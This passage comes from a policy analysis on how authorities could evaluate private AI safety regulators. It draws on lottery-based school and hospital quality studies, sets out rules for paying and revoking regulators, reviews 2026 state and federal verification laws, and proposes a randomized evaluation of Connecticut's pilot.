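Studies that looked only at patients who had the operation missed the harm. To avoid the same mistake, an authority could count incidents among all developers that applied to Regulator A, including those A rejected. A would then gain less by rejecting applicants. This would be unfair to a regulator that refused a client outside its expertise, so the authority might exempt refusals it approved in advance.

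### Checking everyone's score with a small lottery

An authority that cannot assign every developer to a regulator by lottery can still assign some of them that way to test the scores it gives all regulators. Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added*, did this for schools in Boston, where popular schools fill some places by lottery. They scored 51 schools using the results of about 28,000 pupils. At the 28 schools with usable lotteries, they checked whether pupils who won a place gained as much as the scores predicted.

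They tried raw test results, results adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores, and the growth in each pupil's scores, adjusted for background. Raw results were a very poor guide to how much a school taught. If one school was 10 points ahead of another on raw results, the best estimate of the true difference in their effects was only 0.8 points. The estimate was 6.4 points for a 10-point lead in adjusted results and 7.5 points for a 10-point lead in growth.

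Angrist and colleagues also simulated a decision much like revoking a licence. In the simulation, they closed the lowest-ranked school that wasn't a charter school (a publicly funded school that operates independently) and sent its pupils to an average school. The table gives those pupils' average gain in standard deviations of test scores.

| How officials rank the schools | Gain for pupils | Share of the possible gain |
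|---|---|---|
| Raw test results | 0.06 | 15% |
| Growth in scores | 0.24 | 65% |
| Growth in scores, corrected with lottery results | 0.32 | 85% |
| True effect | 0.37 | 100% |

These are averages, and the result varied between simulations. If the gains were roughly normally distributed, closing the school with the worst raw results would have harmed its pupils nearly 40% of the time. Ranking schools by growth would have reduced that to about 5%, and adding the lottery results would have reduced it to well under 1%. The simulation leaves out the disruption of closing a school, so the true risk is higher.

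On average, lottery winners gained 86% of what the adjusted results predicted and 95% of what the growth scores predicted. However, the predictions for individual schools were wrong by more than chance could explain, and without the charter schools' lotteries, the two averages fell to 55% and 68%. Similarly, scores that worked well for regulators of chatbots might predict poorly for regulators of agents.

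Angrist and colleagues also used the lotteries to improve the estimates for schools without them. They measured how large the errors in the ordinary scores tended to be, then corrected every school's score accordingly. This assumes that the errors are similar at schools with and without lotteries. Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2024) later developed two more ways to estimate the effects of schools with places to spare, in *Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries*.

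Sometimes chance can substitute for a lottery. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2017) uses the fact that ambulance companies prefer particular hospitals, so similar patients in the same area can end up in different ones. Hospitals with better scores gave better care, and a two-standard-deviation improvement in a combined quality score reduced deaths and readmissions by roughly 15%. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the strongest predictor of patients' results was the hospital's death rate over the previous three years.

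Past outcomes were therefore a useful guide to hospitals but not to job-training centres. Nobody yet knows which of the two AI regulators would resemble, and an authority could find out as follows:

1. Score every regulator from the records of all its clients, using risk adjustment.
2. Ask a group of new clients to name several regulators that they would accept, and draw lots to decide which one each client gets.
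3. Before oversight starts, write down how far the scores predict that the groups' incident rates will differ.
4. Have someone other than the regulators measure the actual difference, and compare it with the prediction.

If the scores predict that regulator A's new clients will have 20% fewer incidents than regulator B's, but they have only 15% fewer, the gap is three-quarters of its predicted size. Officials could then reduce the gaps between all regulators' scores by a quarter. They should also check each pair of regulators separately, because errors can cancel out. For example, if two gaps were each predicted to be 10% but turned out to be 20% and zero, the average would still match the prediction.

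The lottery should use companies that deploy AI, since there are too few developers to give a precise estimate. Regulators should not know which clients came from the lottery, or they may give those clients extra attention. Officials would need to repeat the lottery once the scores affect licences, because a formula that worked before may fail when regulators choose clients with it in mind.

### Paying for vigilance

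Where incidents are too rare to use any of these scores, an authority could reward regulators for monitoring carefully. It can see within months how carefully a regulator monitors, and this approach does not penalise regulators for bad luck or for accepting a risky client.

A flat fee would not achieve this. Bova and colleagues note that if the government pays the same amount for every client and cannot tell a careful regulator from a careless one, carelessness is more profitable. A simplified calculation shows how large the fee must be under the rule they recommend, which withholds it from regulators caught missing unsafe behaviour. Let g be the fee per client, c the cost of vigilance and q the probability that the government discovers a miss. If clients are safe under a vigilant regulator and unsafe under a lax one, the vigilant regulator earns g − c and the lax one earns (1 − q)g on average.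 Vigilance pays when

q × g > c.

If vigilance costs $1 million per client, the fee has to exceed $4 million when the government discovers a quarter of the misses, and $2 million when it discovers half. A government with weak inspectors therefore has to pay much more for the same effect. Bova and colleagues also warn against making the payments too generous, because strong deterrence can slow developers down where the risk is low.

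The main objection to rewarding vigilance is that regulators can fake it by writing long reports and running thousands of tests that they know their clients will pass. The auditors in Gujarat submitted the reports the law required, and many of their readings were false. Bova and colleagues' rule is less vulnerable to this than rewarding the number of inspections, because payment depends on what the regulator missed.

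To find problems that Regulator A misses, officials could add a known weakness to a test copy of a client's system, with the client's cooperation, and see whether A finds it. They could also repeat a random sample of A's tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. These checks would expose a regulator that was only pretending to look for problems, but they would not measure its contribution.

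Rewarding activity also assumes that officials know which activities work. Barnow, in *The Role of Performance Management in Workforce Investment Programs*, says a case can be made for measuring process when particular practices are known to be more effective or cheaper than the alternatives. That is true of some AI safeguards but much less true of whole oversight programmes. An authority that rewarded only approved methods would also discourage regulators from inventing better ones, which is much of the reason for having private regulators. Vigilance seems better suited to being a minimum standard for every regulator than a basis for ranking them.

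### When to revoke

An authority can mistakenly revoke a good regulator's licence or renew a bad one's. If it revokes a good regulator's licence, the clients move to a less effective regulator that has to learn their systems, and the market loses a competitor. The decision is hard to reverse because the old regulator's staff find other jobs. If it renews a bad regulator's licence, the clients have avoidable incidents until someone corrects the mistake.

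Simple rules tend to make one of these mistakes too often. If officials revoke the lowest-ranked regulator's licence every year, they will do so even when all regulators are equally good. If they wait for a statistically significant difference, they will rarely act, because there are few developers.

It is better to compare the expected number of serious incidents under each choice. In this example, after using shrinkage to allow for noise, officials think there is a 60% chance that Regulator A is bad, meaning that its clients have 20 more serious incidents a year than they would under a replacement. Otherwise A is good, and its clients have 10 fewer. The disruption from moving the clients would cause 20 incidents, and the next licence would last five years. The table shows how many incidents each choice would prevent compared with simply renewing.

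| | If A is bad | If A is good | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revoke now | 80 | −70 | 20 |
| Review for a year, then decide | 60 | 0 | 36 |

Revoking now is better than renewing, but a year's review is better than either. The review loses some of the benefit of revoking now if A is bad, but avoids a large loss if A is good. The table's figures are for a review that is always right. A review that was right only 80% of the time would still prevent 24 incidents on average. If the review is 80% accurate, officials should revoke immediately only if they are at least 64% sure that A is bad. If it is always right, they should be at least 78% sure.

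During the review, officials could repeat A's tests, trace how A handled particular faults and assign some of its new clients at random. They could also renew the licence for one year instead of five.

A delay is harder to justify if a single incident could be catastrophic. Officials could then restrict the riskiest products of A's clients during the review, which reduces the danger whether or not A is to blame. If they discover that A falsified its reports or hid a financial interest in a client, they do not need to wait for an estimate.

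## What the 2026 laws on verification organisations would let an evaluator measure

An authority can estimate a regulator's contribution only if it has the right records, and the law largely determines which records exist. An evaluator needs to know who comes under oversight, who chooses the overseer, when oversight starts, which outcomes every company must record in the same way, and who evaluates the results. In 2026 California and Connecticut enacted laws on IVOs, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to license them nationally.

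| | California | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes under oversight | Volunteers | Volunteers | The largest developers |
| Who chooses the IVO | The company | The company | The developer |
| When oversight starts | When a company hires an IVO | From October 2027 | Within about a year of the first usable licence |
| Outcomes recorded for everyone | None | None | Critical safety incidents |
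| Who evaluates | Nobody named | A state department and a university institute | A congressional watchdog, but only the market |

None of the three requires a lottery or a comparison group.

### Volunteers in California

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs, according to the final text of the law reproduced on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 813* (2026). No company has to hire an IVO, but one that does may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

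Each IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods, governance, funding and any changes to its application. It does not have to name its clients, say when oversight of them began or count incidents, and it may redact trade secrets and security details. From these reports alone, an evaluator could not make even Regulator A's crude comparison of 40 events with 28.

The grounds for suspending an IVO include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and weak cybersecurity. They do not include a bad record among its clients, though officials might treat one as a reason to doubt the IVO's competence. The agency could perhaps partly make up for this omission by deciding that adequate documentation includes each client's starting date, incidents and exposure.

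Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters lists, would have required IVOs to report whether safeguards were adequate against observed and potential risks. One version would also have required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions, and under the final law an audit is only relevant evidence. Because the legal benefit is weaker, fewer developers will probably volunteer, and those that do may be mostly careful ones.

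### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo audits by private firms. Developers hire their own auditors under the law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act but later dropped it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

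Developers cannot opt out of a compulsory audit, which is an advantage over California's law. But audits will start on the same day for nearly all large developers, so an evaluator cannot compare early starters with late ones. Companies that qualify later are a poor substitute because they qualify by growing, and growth changes both their products and how people use them.

The auditors check whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to state officials, according to DLA Piper (2026). If those reports begin when most of the law takes effect in January 2027, they will provide one year of records from before the audits, which is too little to show whether the incident rate was already falling.

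### What the FRONTIER Act would record

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. A new official in the Commerce Department would license IVOs, and each "very large" developer would have to hire one. A developer is "very large" if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The deadline for hiring would be one year after the department first licenses an IVO that has room for clients, or 90 days after the developer qualifies as very large, whichever is later. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

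Under the bill, "large" developers, which have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit but no IVO. Very large developers would need both, so an evaluator could compare the two groups to estimate what an IVO adds to an audit. However, the very large developers would include the companies with the most capable models and the most users, and the evaluator could not easily separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the IVO.

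The licensing official would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified did not keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate repair, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored the advice. This is a case-by-case test of responsibility, like the one port inspectors apply to classification societies, but here the IVO has to prove that it was not at fault. An IVO might protect its licence by recommending every repair it can think of.

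The bill would produce good records for tracing individual cases. An IVO would report at least every six months on the weaknesses it found and the repairs it recommended, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The IVO and the developer would both keep the full report and supporting material for at least five years. The department could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. If a second IVO did this assessment without seeing the first IVO's findings, an evaluator could estimate how many weaknesses both had missed.

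The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would review the market every year and report on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. The bill does not require it to determine whether developers with IVOs have fewer incidents.

### Incident reports as outcome data

Some laws make developers report incidents whether or not they have a private regulator. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Connecticut's main AI law of 2026 has no such requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

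These reports could supply the number of incidents for an incident rate, but not the amount of use to divide it by. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but not the number of sessions or agent-hours the developer served. The EU Act requires relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures, without specifying a measure of use. The FRONTIER Act's list resembles SB 53's, but it lets the licensing official require more information by regulation, so officials could add a measure of use without new legislation.

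The definitions also differ. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 injured nobody, so they probably would not qualify under that part of SB 53 but might under the federal bill. If Congress passed the bill, reported incidents could rise even if models behaved as before. An evaluator would have to reclassify old incidents under the new definition, but would have no reports of those that developers did not have to disclose at the time.

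The federal bill could also cut off state data. It would bar states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, audits and independent verification for catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could ask for the federal reports instead. Everyone outside government would depend on the yearly report to Congress, which would contain only anonymous, combined information. That might show an industry trend, but nobody could use it to compare one IVO's clients with another's.

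Even complete reports would contain few incidents, because these laws mainly cover disasters and serious losses of control. The reports are useful as an early warning to officials, but an evaluator who wants to detect a 20% improvement still needs counts of precursor events, and none of these laws requires all developers to count those the same way.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut created its pilot in Public Act 26-15, then repealed it before it began and replaced it in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The new pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to verify AI models against standards for preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. Each IVO proposes which harms it will address, what level of risk is acceptable, how to measure that risk and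 what target to aim for.

The department must evaluate the pilot's "performance and impact" by the end of 2028, in consultation with the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy. The institute chooses the methods and may consider whether the pilot met its targets, how many companies took part, how the pilot affected innovation and whether it should continue. The evaluation must also review similar laws in other states.

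Meeting a target, like meeting any fixed threshold, is weak evidence that an IVO contributed. Here an IVO could even propose a target that its clients already meet.

The same act requires much better evidence from a pilot of new fire inspection schedules than from the AI pilot. The fire inspection pilot must compare participating towns with their own earlier records and, where practicable, with similar towns outside the pilot. The baseline should cover two years if the data exist (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026). The AI pilot has no such requirement, but nothing in the act stops the institute from using the same approach.

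However, the new version of the pilot leaves only 15 months to approve IVOs, find participants and measure a result before the evaluation is due. The repealed version, described in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), would have allowed 18 months by starting the pilot in July 2027. The new version starts three months later but keeps the same deadline.

### A 15-month evaluation plan

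Suppose 120 companies want an IVO to verify AI agents that answer customers' questions about their accounts. The act does not restrict the pilot to the developers of large models, so IVOs could propose to verify models as such companies use them. The institute could run the evaluation as follows:

1. From October 2027 to January 2028, the department approves the IVOs and makes them all use one definition of a precursor event: an agent shows, or tries to show, one customer's personal data to somebody else.
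2. From February to April 2028, all 120 companies record these events and their number of sessions, before any IVO starts work.
3. At the end of April, the institute publishes its analysis plan and then draws lots. Sixty companies start with their chosen IVOs in May, and the other 60 wait until November.
4. From May to October, both groups keep recording, and independent auditors search random samples of raw logs for events that the companies missed.
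5. In November and December, the institute analyses the results.

The act already lets the department decide what IVOs must put in their applications and how they share data. But companies still waiting for an IVO have no duty to report, so they would have to agree to report data as a condition of entering the lottery.

The published plan should state the main outcome, that changes will be measured as percentages, and the smallest reduction that would justify extending the pilot. It should also commit the institute to comparing all companies that drew an early start with all that drew a late one, including those that later dropped out. Otherwise an IVO could improve its result by losing its worst clients. Publishing the plan before the draw prevents the institute from searching 20 outcomes afterwards for one that looks good.

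With 60 companies in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate reduction in events, about 18%. This calculation uses the formula for clustered trials and assumes that the waiting companies average 20 events each over the six months and that true rates vary by 30% between companies after adjustment for the baseline.

These could be the results, in events per million sessions:

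| | Recorded before | Recorded after | Share recorded after | Estimated true rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early starters | 50 | 36 | 60% | 60 |
| Waiting companies | 50 | 45 | 50% | 90 |

The recorded rates suggest that oversight cut events by 20%, since 36 ÷ 45 = 0.8. But the IVOs also made their clients keep better logs, so a larger share of their events was recorded, and the estimated true rates give a reduction of a third. This larger figure is less certain because it relies on the auditors' samples. Even if the auditors found 200 events in each group, uncertainty about the share of events recorded would alone give a range of about 20% to 44%. The institute should publish both figures and say in advance which one will be its main result.

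### Questions the plan would leave open

An evaluator could use the lottery to estimate the average effect of the five IVOs, but the department has to decide about each one. If the 120 companies split evenly, each IVO would have 24. Under the same assumptions, a six-month comparison of two IVOs would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 28% or more. Officials would also have to assign companies to those IVOs at random, because the lottery only sets starting dates and companies would otherwise choose their own IVO.

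Six months is also too short to learn whether an effect lasts. Once the waiting companies start in November, they no longer show what happens without oversight. The institute could keep a third group waiting until 2029, but that would make the other two groups smaller and the first result less precise.

Part of the measured effect might come from the law of evidence rather than from the IVOs' work. In Connecticut, a company sued over an injury or property damage can show the court that an IVO verified its model, if the harm falls within what the IVO checked. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required repair. A company might therefore make repairs mainly to protect itself in court. The repairs would still prevent harm, but the same IVO might achieve less in a state without such a rule. (For the privacy events in this example, the incentive would be weaker,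 because the rule covers only claims for personal injury or property damage.)

Officials could learn little from the results about companies that never apply or the developers that supply the models. The study would also miss the benefit of any repair a developer makes for all its customers at once. Officials could not tell from a fall in wrongly shared account data whether an IVO could prevent an agent from attacking a hospital's network.

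If only ten companies volunteer, the lottery is probably not worth running as a test of incident rates. The institute would learn more by recording what each IVO found, what the company had already found and when the company made each repair. It should still collect a baseline, because companies might join later and nobody could measure the earlier months then.

Virginia has not yet decided whether to have IVOs, so it could build these records into a law from the start. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) required a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026. The study had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, how people evaluate safeguards now and what a scheme would cost. The act did not require the commission to consider how the state would determine whether IVOs had made a difference.

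### Cost, confidentiality and delay

Connecticut's department must run the pilot "within available appropriations", so it may have no extra money for auditors or a long study. The most expensive parts of the plan are collecting logs from 120 companies and checking them independently. The institute could save money by auditing a random 30 companies instead of all 120, but the correction for logging would be less certain. Dropping the baseline would be a worse way to save money, since companies need most of the same recording equipment anyway. The fire inspection pilot has the same budget restriction, and legislators still asked for a baseline.

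Companies will also worry about sharing raw logs, which can contain customers' personal details and reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use. The auditors could search the logs on each company's premises and take away only counts. Publishing totals for 60 companies would reveal little about any one of them. This works badly for the largest developers, because totals for an IVO with only one or two clients would largely reveal each client's figures. For those developers, a government evaluator may have to see the figures in private and publish only a conclusion, which outsiders could not check.

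The most serious objection to the plan is that it makes companies wait for oversight that might prevent harm. If oversight cuts recorded events by 20%, a six-month wait for 60 companies allows 60 × 20 × 0.2 = 240 events that oversight would have prevented. The three-month baseline for all 120 companies allows another 240. Most would be near misses, and some of the waiting would happen anyway if five new IVOs could not take on 120 clients at once. In that case, a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first. But if an IVO finds a fault that could seriously hurt someone, it should warn the waiting companies immediately, even though that makes the comparison less informative.

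Delay is a problem for legislators, who want an answer before they decide whether to extend the pilot. They could treat the institute's report, due in January 2029, as an interim result. The pilot continues for another 26 months after that, long enough to randomly assign new participants to IVOs and see whether the early participants' improvement lasted.
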